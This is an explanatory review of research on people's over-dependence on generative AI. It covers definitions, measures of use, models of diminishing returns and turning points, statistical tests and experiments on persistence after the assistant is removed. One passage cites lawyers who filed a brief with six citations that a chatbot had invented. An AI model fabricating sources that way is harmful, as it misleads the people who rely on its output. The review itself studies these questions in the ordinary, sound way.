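# Over-dependence on generative AI: effects on thinking and creativity, and whether more use brings less benefit

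## What over-dependence on AI means and how it is measured

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, code or images on request. People use these AI assistants, or chatbots, to draft essays, fix programs and work through problems, and they often produce better work with them. Over-dependence on generative AI means relying on it so much that a person's own ability, effort or judgment declines, or that the person fails to catch its errors.

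Researchers in psychology, education, economics and computer science study what people can still do once they no longer have an AI assistant, and whether the benefit of AI keeps growing with use, levels off or turns into a loss. Both questions need carefully defined terms, because a person can use an assistant all day without being over-dependent on it, and a single careless request can cause harm.

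### Useful reliance, over-reliance and over-dependence

Relying on an AI assistant means acting on what it produces. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) draws on older work on automation to distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People can easily rely on a tool they do not much trust, for example when they are in a hurry.

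That older work usually counts accepting a machine's wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting its right advice as under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results without relying on it appropriately, because they would accept its advice even when it was wrong.

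Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from over-dependence, a pattern in which people substitute AI for their own judgment and learning. One of their examples of over-reliance is a group of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a chatbot had invented. Either problem can occur without the other. Those lawyers may have been able to research a case themselves. A student who gets correct solutions to every exercise from an assistant makes no over-reliance error, but may be unable to solve any problems in the exam.

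Better AI therefore does not remove the problem. It makes fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the remaining ones get harder to spot as the output grows more convincing. Users also lose just as much practice however accurate the AI is.

Some lost skills matter more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that few people should regret losing their mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think chatbots are different because chatbots are less reliable and because the abilities at risk (writing, critical reasoning, judgment) underlie so much else. Only the first of these reasons weakens as models improve.

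### Why handing work over is often sensible

Psychologists use the broader term "cognitive offloading" for what chatbot users do. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental effort a task demands. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) adds counting on one's fingers and writing a note.

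Offloading a task to a tool, such as writing a note instead of remembering something, frees working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are using at the moment. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people rely more on their own memory when offloading takes more time or effort, and more on the tool when offloading gets easier. The paper's subtitle, "Boosting performance but diminishing memory", describes both the benefit and the drawback. For a shopping list, the benefit outweighs the drawback.

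Offloading a task to AI is less worthwhile when the point of the task was to remember something. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. An experienced accountant who has an AI assistant reconcile two ledgers saves an afternoon, but a trainee who makes the same request and gets the same result misses the practice that would have taught her to notice when ledgers are wrong. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that whether someone is a learner depends on the field. A senior programmer who picks up an unfamiliar code library, for example, is a learner again.

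### Performance with the assistant and ability without it

Learning researchers had reason to distrust good practice scores long before chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what can be observed during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that lets people keep a skill and apply it elsewhere. The two can move in opposite directions. They describe an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which students learned to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. Students who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who practised the kinds in mixed order did better a week later. British postal workers who packed their typing practice into fewer days reached each level of skill in fewer days than colleagues who spread it out, but retained the skill less well. Learners tend to mistake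 smooth practice for lasting learning.

Because an AI assistant makes practice go smoothly, it helps to distinguish assisted performance, how well a person does while AI is available, from unassisted performance, how well the same person does without it.

Lena, an invented student, scores 60 on a mathematics test without AI in September. She does her homework that term with a chatbot and averages 85. In the December exam, also without AI, she scores 62. Classmates who also started at 60 but did their homework without AI average 72 on the homework and 70 on the exam.

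Lena's homework looks better than her classmates', but she scored eight points below them on the exam. She has gained two points since September, less than she would have gained by working alone. Researchers call this never-skilling, the failure to acquire an ability in the first place. If her score had dropped to 55, they would call it deskilling, the loss of an ability she once had. Fan defines the change in ability as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, unassisted ability after a period of use minus unassisted ability before it. ΔK is 2 for Lena and 10 for her classmates, and the damage is the difference between them. Her homework score of 85 is not part of the calculation.

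Unassisted tests also have limits. If researchers remove the assistant and test people a minute later, a poor score may partly reflect annoyance or disruption to their routine, as Riva and colleagues note. Tests that come after a delay and use new problems are more convincing. Some people will hardly ever work without AI again, so their unassisted ability matters mainly for catching AI's errors and coping when it fails.

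### What different studies can show

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the AI. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the AI, allowing for chance variation. This is the strongest design for establishing cause and effect. Studies of this kind range from a few minutes of fraction problems to a school term, and they tend to be small and narrow. Researchers can give people an assistant, but the people choose how to use it. Fan finds three experiments that randomized the kind of help on offer (for example, hints or solutions) and none that randomized how much of the thinking participants did themselves. When an experiment reports that participants who asked for explanations learned more than those who asked for answers, that comparison is usually not randomized.

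A before-and-after study follows the same people, or the same workplace, before and after AI is introduced. It can include professionals doing their actual work. But its results also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, so without a comparison group they can be badly misleading. In Lena's case, such a study would wrongly show that AI had helped her by two points.

Researchers use surveys to ask people, usually once, how much they use AI and how they think. Surveys are cheap and can cover many occupations, but they cannot show whether the heavy use or the weak reasoning came first, and the measures of both are often people's opinions of themselves.

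Large-scale test data fix the second of those faults. The 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, includes figures on how many students use AI. It provides actual test scores from far larger samples than any experiment's, but it doesn't show whether AI use affects scores or the reverse.

AI companies' records are larger still, with millions of conversations, but they show only what users did with the assistant. Fan finds no study of general-purpose assistants that links people's conversations to their later unassisted ability at any meaningful scale.

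Surveys and test data are both subject to selection effects, which are differences between heavy and light users that existed before they used AI. AI may look harmful because struggling students turn to chatbots for help, or beneficial because ambitious students adopt them first. Statisticians can adjust for what they have measured, such as family income or earlier grades, but they usually have no measure of motivation.

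To compare results across studies, researchers convert them to an effect size, written d or SD. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores typically spread. Suppose Lena's result is typical, so that students who used AI average 62 on the exam and the rest average 70, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Then d is 8/16, or half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would score at about the 31st percentile of the other group.

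Percentages alone can be confusing. Fan reports a 17% loss both for high-school students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot and for developers who had learned a code library with AI. The students' loss is relative to the comparison group's score. Riva and colleagues report that the developers scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the comparison group. That gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the comparison group's score. The effect size for the developers, 0.74, avoids this ambiguity.

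The review by Riva and colleagues, whose final search was on 19 October 2026, sorts the evidence under four mechanisms. AI can replace the practice that builds skill, or support it with hints and feedback. It can also change how competent people think they and the tool are, and individual changes can add up across an organisation, for instance by making everyone's ideas more alike. The reviewers looked for results that contradict the pessimistic view and found several, including learning gains from a purpose-built tutor. Most of the studies lasted minutes to weeks, and the latest unassisted test in any randomized experiment they list came after three months. The reviewers did not pool the results or search exhaustively, so the review is more useful for finding evidence than for judging the size of the effects.

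Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) searched more systematically, though only for harms, in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Of the 584 empirical papers they collected, 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports from adults and university students. Their keyword searches ended in August 2025, before several of the larger experiments appeared.

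### Measuring how much people use AI

Usage intensity, the amount of AI use, is harder to measure than it sounds. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) uses a typical set of questions: how often the person used a chatbot in the past week, how long a session lasts, and, on seven-point scales, whether they think they overuse it or depend on it. The top answer for frequency is more than six times a week, so someone who opens a chatbot once a day gives the same answer as someone who opens it fifty times a day. This makes it hard to find the point where use becomes excessive. Other studies count the number of different AI tools a person uses, which is a better measure of curiosity than of reliance.

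Asking people whether they are dependent on AI is an imperfect measure, because they mean different things by dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) took it to mean constant use, delegation and declining ability. The software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) mostly associated it with getting routine work done faster. Some longer questionnaires borrow from research on smartphone addiction. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) criticizes current questionnaires for putting practical help with planning on the same scale as a loss of self-confidence.

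Another approach is to classify what people ask for. Fan reports that 32.6% of conversations in Anthropic's records of Claude use are "directive", meaning that the user hands over a task and takes the result. Among 574,740 student conversations, about 47% fell into a similar category. The share of requests for finished answers is a closer measure of over-dependence than the number of sessions. But it doesn't distinguish a student who uses AI to avoid an exercise from one who uses it to format a bibliography, and nobody has yet checked these labels against what users went on to learn.

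*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) calls frequency of use the least important thing to understand about reliance. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better measure. They record a person's keystrokes, clicks and screens, divide the work into steps, and have a language model estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps observed and m is the estimated number without AI. Suppose a programmer completes a job in ten steps, one of which is asking the assistant to write a login page that would have taken seven steps by hand. Then m is 16 and the score is 6/16, or about 0.38. A simple count would show one use of AI in ten steps.

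They tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had a limit of one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the four-hour group. The number of exchanges with the AI, the time spent using it and the amount of code it produced did not reliably differ between the groups. The two groups also rated the work as almost equally mentally demanding, at 3.63 and 3.56.

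This evidence is only suggestive. Developers in the rushed group kept about three times as large a share of AI-written code (15.2% against 5.2%), but with only 20 people in each group, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of steps that involved AI did differ significantly, at 16.4% against 9.7%. So a count of AI use can work as a measure, depending on what it counts. The result also does not show that people are unaware of their own dependence, because mental demand is not the same as felt reliance.

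A high score also does not prove over-dependence. When Padmakumar and colleagues quizzed the developers about the code they had just submitted, those with higher scores understood their code only slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 after the researchers excluded 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. Excluding the cases that fit worst will strengthen almost any correlation, so the smaller figure is safer to rely on. Five of the 11 said they had used AI to build features they did not know how to build alone, and at least one had discussed the plan back and forth with it before settling on an approach.

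## What diminishing returns to AI use would look like

People who warn against using AI too much may be making any of three claims, often without distinguishing them. The mildest is diminishing returns, where each extra use still helps, but less than the one before. A stronger claim is that beyond some turning point, more use lowers the total benefit, so a graph of benefit against use looks like an upside-down U. The strongest claim is that any use does harm, so the best amount is none.

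If returns are only diminishing, people have no reason to cut back unless the extra use takes up their time or money. Someone past a turning point should cut back, but may still be much better off than with no AI at all. A finding that heavy users do worse than moderate users is therefore not a reason to ban AI.

Each pattern also requires different evidence. To show diminishing returns, researchers need results at three or more levels of use, with a smaller gain from, for example, five hours a week to ten than from none to five. To show a turning point, they need results that fall from one level of use to a higher one by more than chance would explain. To show that any use does harm, they need a group without AI that outperforms even the lightest users. Most experiments give one group an assistant and the other nothing, so they compare only two levels of use and provide little evidence about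 the levels between or beyond them. If the group with AI does worse, the amount its members used did harm on average, but a smaller amount might still have helped.

The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Lena, the invented student, might get better homework marks with every extra hour of chatbot use, though by a smaller amount each time, while each hour lowered her exam score. Her assisted performance would then show diminishing returns, and her unassisted performance would show harm from any use. Even a single outcome can have more than one curve, as in one study of innovative behaviour that found two curves bending in opposite directions.

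### Why the curve might bend

People tend to hand over the tasks that suit an AI assistant best. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company in China whose salespeople could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes with an internal AI assistant, instead of 40 to 60 minutes by hand. But a salesperson makes only so many visits, and the next-best use saves less time. When the company required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

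Returns diminish as people run out of tasks well suited to AI. This alone would not make the total benefit fall, because a sensible user would stop once the next task brought no benefit. The total falls only if people continue past that point out of habit, to meet a quota, or because they misjudge what AI does well.

Checking the output also takes time. Suppose an AI assistant saves a lawyer 30 minutes of drafting on a routine letter, and she spends 5 minutes checking it. On an unusual contract it also saves 30 minutes of drafting, but she needs 40 to check it because she has not thought the clauses through herself. The contract then takes her 10 minutes longer than if she had drafted it herself. If she skips the check, she risks missing errors.

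A better assistant does not always solve this. In the mathematical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), workers put in less effort as the tool becomes more proficient. If the tool still fails just as often, workers are trying less hard when it does, and average output falls under some assumptions about how output depends on effort.

The remaining reason is that skills decline without use, and learners who don't practice them never develop them. Aouad and colleagues compare the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which every subgroup improves while the overall average gets worse. To take invented numbers, suppose AI raises a skilled worker's output from 10 units to 11 and an unskilled worker's from 5 to 7. If 80% of the staff are skilled before AI arrives, average output is 9. If reliance on AI then reduces the skilled share to 40%, average output is 8.6,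 although AI helps every worker at her current level of skill. The model concerns how capable the tool is rather than how often people use it, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, extend the worry to the general knowledge a society shares.

Lost skill can take longer to notice than the other two reasons. A worker notices a bad draft the same day, but may not notice for months that she has become worse at drafting.

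### A worked example

Amara, a hypothetical analyst, hands over a share u of her tasks to an AI assistant, where u runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Her immediate gain, as a fraction of what she produced without AI, is u − 0.625u². The squared term represents the output lost to less suitable tasks and extra checking. The slope is 1 − 1.25u, so each further task adds less than the last, and the gain peaks at u = 0.8, where Amara produces 40% more than she did without AI.

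Now suppose that lost skill eventually costs her 0.25u.

| Share handed over (u) | Immediate gain | Later skill cost | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The peak moves to u = 0.6. If Amara raises u from 0.6 to 0.8, her output rises by 0.025 at first. Once her skill has declined, her output is 0.025 lower than if she had stayed at 0.6. A month-long study would detect the initial gain but end before the loss appeared.

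Amara does better handing everything over to AI than working without it. Her curve is also fairly flat near its peak, and any share between 0.5 and 0.7 gives her at least 97% of the best long-run result. Going slightly past the peak therefore does her little harm, and researchers would need a great deal of data to find exactly where the peak is.

If AI use u causes a skill loss of ku, the long-run benefit peaks at u = 0.8(1 − k). When k is 0, the peak stays at 0.8. When k is 1 or more, the peak is at zero and any use does harm in the long run. People who agree about the immediate gain can therefore disagree about whether to use AI at all, because they assume different values of k.

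*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses a similar curve, with a squared term because people hand the easiest tasks to AI first. In its model, a person's skill eventually settles at the share of the work she still does herself, so an analyst who uses AI for half her time ends up with half her potential skill. This is an assumption, not a measurement, and for a tool that helps novices and experts equally it amounts to k = 1, much harsher than Amara's 0.25.

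They also show that a worker might knowingly accept a long-run loss. In their illustrative settings, with a moderately useful tool (α = 1 in their notation), the best plan is to hand over an eighth of the work. Output immediately rises by about 11%, then falls as skill declines, and settles about 1.6% below its starting level. A worker who cares more about the near future can reasonably choose this. Caosun and Aral use "trap" only for cases where the choice leaves the worker worse off than if she had never had AI, for example because a manager focused on quarterly output sets the level of use and does not bear the consequences of the lost skill.

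Amara chose her share once, but reliance can also reinforce itself. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that people delegate more whenever AI outperforms their own work. Delegation reduces their skill, which makes AI look even better by comparison. People in this model end up either highly skilled and delegating almost nothing, or unskilled and delegating almost everything, and a small initial difference can decide which. More capable AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely and makes delegation look successful for longer before the loss of skill becomes apparent.

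Cutting back may then be harder than starting. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population whose members copy their more successful peers, and finds that a temporary period of cheap AI can leave them relying on it after the price rises again. All of these models assume that reliance erodes skill, so they can help work out what would follow from that, but they cannot establish whether skill declines or how fast.

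### Testing for a turning point

Researchers usually look for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic curve to data on how much people use AI and how well they do. The curve is result = a + bx + cx², where x is the amount of use. If c is negative and statistically significant, many researchers conclude that there is a turning point. But c is also negative when results rise ever more slowly and never fall.

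Lind and Mehlum (2010) propose a stricter test in *With or Without U?*. The slope of the fitted curve at any point is b + 2cx. For an inverted U, the slope must be significantly positive at the lowest level of use in the data and significantly negative at the highest. Their 2007 draft applies the test to national income and inequality, using 232 observations from 29 countries. The squared term was significant at the 1% level, which would normally have been enough to conclude that there was an inverted U. The downward slope among the richest observations was less certain, with a p-value of about 0.03, because the estimated turning point was close to the top of the data. Lind and Mehlum concluded that the inverted U was real but that the evidence for it was weaker than the conventional method suggested.

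Lind and Mehlum's test still assumes that the true curve is quadratic, and it can give a badly wrong result if the curve rises and then levels off. Suppose people who use AI for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours a week gain 0, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 points. More use never reduces the gain, but the best-fitting quadratic climbs to 4.5 points at about four hours and then drops to 3.6 at six. With enough people in the sample, that false drop would pass the test.

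To avoid this, *Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) fits one straight line to the low values of use and another to the high values. A turning point requires the lines to slope in opposite directions and both slopes to be statistically significant. In the example, the line for low values rises and the other is flat, so there is no turning point. The boundary between low and high values is hard to choose. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure shifts it to give the weaker line more statistical power at the expense of the stronger one.

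After Simonsohn (2017) presented the test online in *Two-lines*, a reader, Yair Heller, produced a case in which it gave false alarms about 20% of the time because the data were noisier in one segment than in the other. Standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed the problem. The test can also miss a real turning point if the sample contains few heavy users, so a negative result does not rule one out.

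The survey behind a well-known claim that creativity peaks at moderate AI use is at least as compatible with a benefit that levels off. Huang (2025), in *Unlocking creativity with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 188 creative workers how much they used AI and, a week later, asked their supervisors how creative they were. The squared term in the regression was significant, and Huang concluded that creativity peaks at moderate use. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data with the two-lines test and got a p-value of 0.81, far from significant. On the seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the workers scored below 2, and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. Creativity rose steeply among the light users, and a quadratic curve fitted to a steep rise followed by a flat stretch has to turn down eventually, even if creativity doesn't fall. When Simonsohn dropped the workers who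 scored below 2, the decline among heavy users disappeared, although every heavy user was still in the data.

Weaknesses in research on U-shaped and inverted U-shaped curves predate generative AI. *Thinking about U*, by Haans, Pieters and He, reviewed 110 articles in the *Strategic Management Journal* and found that they usually fell short in both theorizing and testing these curves.

### How selection creates a false curve

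Even a bend that passes the two-lines test may not be caused by AI, because people choose how much to use it. Suppose AI adds 3 points to a moderate user's test score and 5 points to a heavy user's, and that capable, curious students use it moderately while struggling students use it heavily. Without AI, the non-users would average 66, the moderate users 72 and the heavy users 60. Researchers would see averages of 66, 75 and 65, so scores would appear to rise and then fall with use.

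The heavy users would lose two points if they cut back to moderate use, even though the data form a convincing inverted U and a newspaper might well report that heavy AI use lowers students' scores by ten points. No test of the curve's shape can reveal this, because the bend in the data is real but comes from differences between the students. The curve between AI use and test scores in the PISA 2025 data is open to the same doubt.

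Lack of time can produce the same pattern. The freelance developers who had one hour to build a web application handed more of the work to AI than those who had four. If hurried people also do worse work, heavy AI use will be correlated with bad results even where AI is helping.

Selection can also make heavy use look more beneficial than it is. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), the companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise most intensively tend to have higher revenue and market value per employee. AI may have made them more productive, or firms that were already productive may have been keener to adopt it. In regressions that relate companies' earlier finances to their later use, the link was positive for two of the four measures of use, but not statistically significant for either.

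### Randomizing the amount of use

Randomly assigning how much AI each person uses would remove the selection problem, but randomizing access alone is not enough. In the field experiment behind *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Alibaba randomized which customer-service agents got an AI assistant, and the agents then decided when and how to use it. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot identify the best level of use.

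An experiment could settle whether AI use has diminishing returns by randomly assigning people to no AI or to one of several amounts of it, letting them work that way for months, and then testing them both with and without it. None of the sources here does all of this, but three studies each do part of it.

Huang's paper also includes two experiments, which are better evidence than the survey. Participants had 15 minutes to help a student find a way to make money from $10 in seed capital. They were randomly assigned to send ChatGPT at most one prompt, four to six prompts, or at least nine. In the larger experiment, with 319 people, two trained judges gave average creativity ratings of 2.62, 3.09 and 2.68 out of 7 for light, moderate and heavy use, according to the supplement to *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence*. The drop from moderate to heavy use was 0.36 standard deviations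 (p = 0.01). A smaller experiment with 139 business professionals had the same pattern, with ratings of 3.49, 4.02 and 3.39.

This is evidence of a turning point, but only for assisted performance on a 15-minute task. Because everyone had some access to ChatGPT, the experiments cannot show whether using it at all does harm. The heavy group also had to send at least nine prompts, which left less than two minutes for each, including the time to read the answers and write a proposal. Their ideas may have suffered because they had to keep prompting after they ran out of useful questions, which people who use AI heavily by choice don't have to do.

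The medical-device company lowered its quota from 200 queries a month to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with those that had not. Queries fell by about 30%, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. But repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline, and the number of genuine work queries hardly changed. Employees had mainly stopped wasting time on the quota, so the rise in sales is weak evidence of whether they had been using AI too much for real work.

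A gentler way to vary AI use is to change the penalty for each request. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 graduates solve logic puzzles without help, then for 20 minutes with simulated AI help available to all but a control group, then without help again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. People with the smaller penalty asked for help about twice as often, an average of 6.67 times compared with 3.33.

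All three groups got faster at solving puzzles unaided, by 1.95 correct objects a minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. We would expect this order if any AI use slows learning and more use slows it further, but the evidence is thin. The gap between the low-price group and the group without AI was significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level, and so was the difference in the number of requests. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

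Once Wu and colleagues allowed for initial ability, the number of requests for help had practically no relation to how much a person improved (coefficient 0.0004, 95% interval −0.122 to 0.124). A simple comparison would have made asking for help look more harmful, since participants who had asked managed 3.42 correct objects a minute afterwards, against 3.86 for those who had not. The share of time that people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help did predict improvement (coefficient 0.125, interval 0.002 to 0.246). But participants chose for themselves how long to try first, so selection could again explain that result.

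## Effort and persistence after the assistant is removed

People who lose access to an AI assistant may do worse because they know less or because they give up sooner. Those who know less can still learn by working at a problem, but those who give up miss that practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured performance and persistence in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had an AI assistant for a first batch of problems, and nobody had one for the last three. The researchers counted how many of those three each person solved and, as a measure of persistence, how many they skipped.

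### Fraction problems

In Experiment 1, about 350 people began with a batch of 12 fraction problems that got steadily harder, starting with 3/5 + 1/4. The AI group had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the on-screen problem, so typing a few words was enough to get the answer. The control group worked alone. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

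These results overlap, because a skipped problem is also an unsolved one. The AI group left 43% of the problems unsolved (20% skipped and 23% wrong), compared with 26% in the control group (11% skipped and 15% wrong). Extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap, and extra mistakes for the rest.

Experiment 1 had a flaw that may have inflated the gap between the AI and control groups. Researchers who recruit people online usually exclude those who cannot do the task or do not try. But this experiment had no test before the AI group got its assistant, so any screening had to use problems that the AI group could solve with help. A control participant who could not add fractions would fail and be excluded. An equally weak person in the AI group could pass by asking GPT-5, stay in the sample, and then do badly without it.

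Suppose a fifth of the people in each group cannot do fractions and would solve 10% of the final problems, while everyone else would solve 75%. If screening removes the weak fifth from the control group but not from the AI group, the control group averages 75% and the AI group 62%. The 13-point gap appears even though the assistant has harmed nobody in this invented case.

Experiment 2 fixed this with about 670 people. Everyone attempted three easy fraction problems without help before learning their group, so the screening was the same for both groups. The control group also got a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen after the pretest. The sidebar disappeared before the final problems so that both groups lost a resource.

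The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. That is a difference of about one problem for every six people. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they skipped. The researchers changed both the screening and the sidebar, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gap. This experiment was larger and fairer, so it is the better guide to the size of the effect.

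Dropout can bias a comparison even when the groups start out equal. Working alone is more tedious, so weak or impatient people may have left the control group more often, which would make the remaining control participants look better. To check for this, Liu and colleagues kept only participants who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 in each group. This filter removed 59% of the AI group and 54% of the control group, so the AI group seems to have been slightly weaker from the start. Among those who remained, the AI group solved 78% of the problems and the control group 85% (p = 0.03). The AI group skipped 7% and the control group 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

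This check is more reassuring about skill than about persistence. People who quit an online study are presumably less persistent, and three easy fraction problems do not measure persistence.

### Reading comprehension

Experiment 3 replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each question presented two short texts that disagreed and asked how the author of one would respond to the other. The 201 people recruited answered one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because that was too little time to read the texts.

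| Experiment | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI group 57%, control 74% | AI group 20%, control 11% |
| 2: fractions, with pretest | AI group 71%, control 77% | no significant difference |
| 3: reading | AI group 76%, control 89% | AI group 8%, control 1% |

After exclusions, 168 people remained. The effect size was 0.42 for both solving and skipping, but because the sample was small, the true effect on solving could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.73. When Liu and colleagues dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, that group still solved fewer problems than the control group (78% against 89%). This experiment is the strongest evidence that people give up sooner, because the screening was fair and the control group almost never skipped.

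### How people used the assistant

The researchers also divided the AI group in Experiment 2 by how participants had used the assistant. On the final problems, those who had asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Those who had not used the assistant solved 89%.

The participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were shaky on fractions had more reason to ask for the answer. We therefore can't conclude that asking for answers lowers scores by 12 points or that asking for hints doesn't lower them.

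The 89% shows how strong this selection can be. People who ignored the assistant can't have learned anything from it, yet they beat the control group by 12 points, probably because they were already better at fractions or more determined. The control group must have included similar people, but they couldn't be identified because no one in that group was offered an assistant. Comparing answer-seekers with the whole control group therefore matches people who wanted help with a group that includes some who would have refused it.

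Arithmetic can correct part of this. Suppose a tenth of the AI group ignored the assistant. A tenth of the control group would then be the same sort of people, and would also solve about 89% of the problems. The rest of the control group would average about 76%, against 69% for the people who did use AI. Using the assistant would therefore lower the solve rate by nearly 7 points, close to the original 6. This correction works only for users as a whole and can't separate hints from answers, because nobody knows which control participants would have asked for which.

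Liu and colleagues also report that the answer-seekers did worse on the final problems than on their own pretest. This comparison is more persuasive because it compares people with themselves, but the final problems were harder. Each pretest problem took one operation, while two of the three final problems took two or more. Weak students' scores would probably drop more than stronger students' on harder problems, whatever they had done in between. Randomly giving some people an assistant that offers only hints would be a much better test, and the researchers call their evidence for hints tentative.

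The instructions also affected how much people relied on the assistant. In Experiment 1, the researchers asked the AI group to try to use it. In Experiment 2, they invited people to ask for hints, answers or solutions as they liked, so those who asked for answers were partly following the instructions.

### Why people might give up sooner

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how much effort people expect a task to take. After watching an assistant solve a problem in seconds, a person may come to expect that speed and find two minutes with a pencil tedious. They compare this to the way people get used to a higher income and stop enjoying it. The change would reinforce itself, because each time people hand over a task, working alone feels harder and handing over the next one becomes more attractive. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never struggle through a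 problem don't find out that they can, and so misjudge when it is worth carrying on.

None of the three experiments varied how quickly the assistant answered, so these explanations remain proposals.

Lack of practice alone could explain much of the fraction result. The control group worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand. In both fraction experiments, the first final problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the first batch, and the next one reused the sum 2/3 + 1/4. Many control participants had therefore already done the calculation, while people who had asked GPT-5 for the answer had at most read it. Less practice should lead mainly to more wrong answers, as in Experiment 2, where the groups differed in how many problems they solved but not significantly in how many they skipped.

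Practice is a weaker explanation for the reading result. Adults do not become much better readers over five questions, although the control group may have learned how this type of question works. A better test would let people use AI on reading questions and then give them fraction problems without it. If they still gave up sooner, a lack of practice could not be the reason.

Another possibility is that people were annoyed or thrown off when the assistant was removed. The instructions had warned the AI group that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, so the loss should not have been a complete surprise. The control group's sidebar was meant to account for any remaining disruption, but losing a page of tips is very different from losing a tool that can solve the whole problem.

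Low stakes probably made skipping more common. Participants were told that their pay did not depend on correct answers. In the reading experiment, they received $3.40 for about 13 minutes, and anyone who clicked through to the end earned the same amount sooner. Both groups received flat pay, so it cannot explain the gap between them by itself. But because giving up did not reduce their pay, even a slight loss of patience could have led participants to skip problems. It is unknown whether the gap would persist with a small bonus for each correct answer, let alone on an exam that mattered.

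A less obvious difference is in the instructions. In Experiment 2, the researchers strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. In Experiment 3, they again encouraged the control group to take their time. The AI group's instructions contained no such encouragement. This advice may well make people persist longer, and working on paper will reduce their mistakes with fractions. Experiment 1 did not have this problem and found the largest gap, but it had the screening flaw.

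The expectation theory is plausible, but the fraction results can be explained without it. The reading result fits the theory better, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that people who have just had an easy time want to be finished.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants used AI only briefly and were tested immediately afterwards, and that the assistant gave complete answers on demand. An assistant that asked questions instead might not have the same effect. They still warn that small losses could add up over years. Their experiments can't support or refute this because they didn't test whether the losses last, and losses that disappeared overnight would add up to very little, however often they happened. Other experiments, including a high-school mathematics trial and one with software developers, have also found lower unaided scores after practice with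 AI, but they tested what people had learned rather than whether they gave up.

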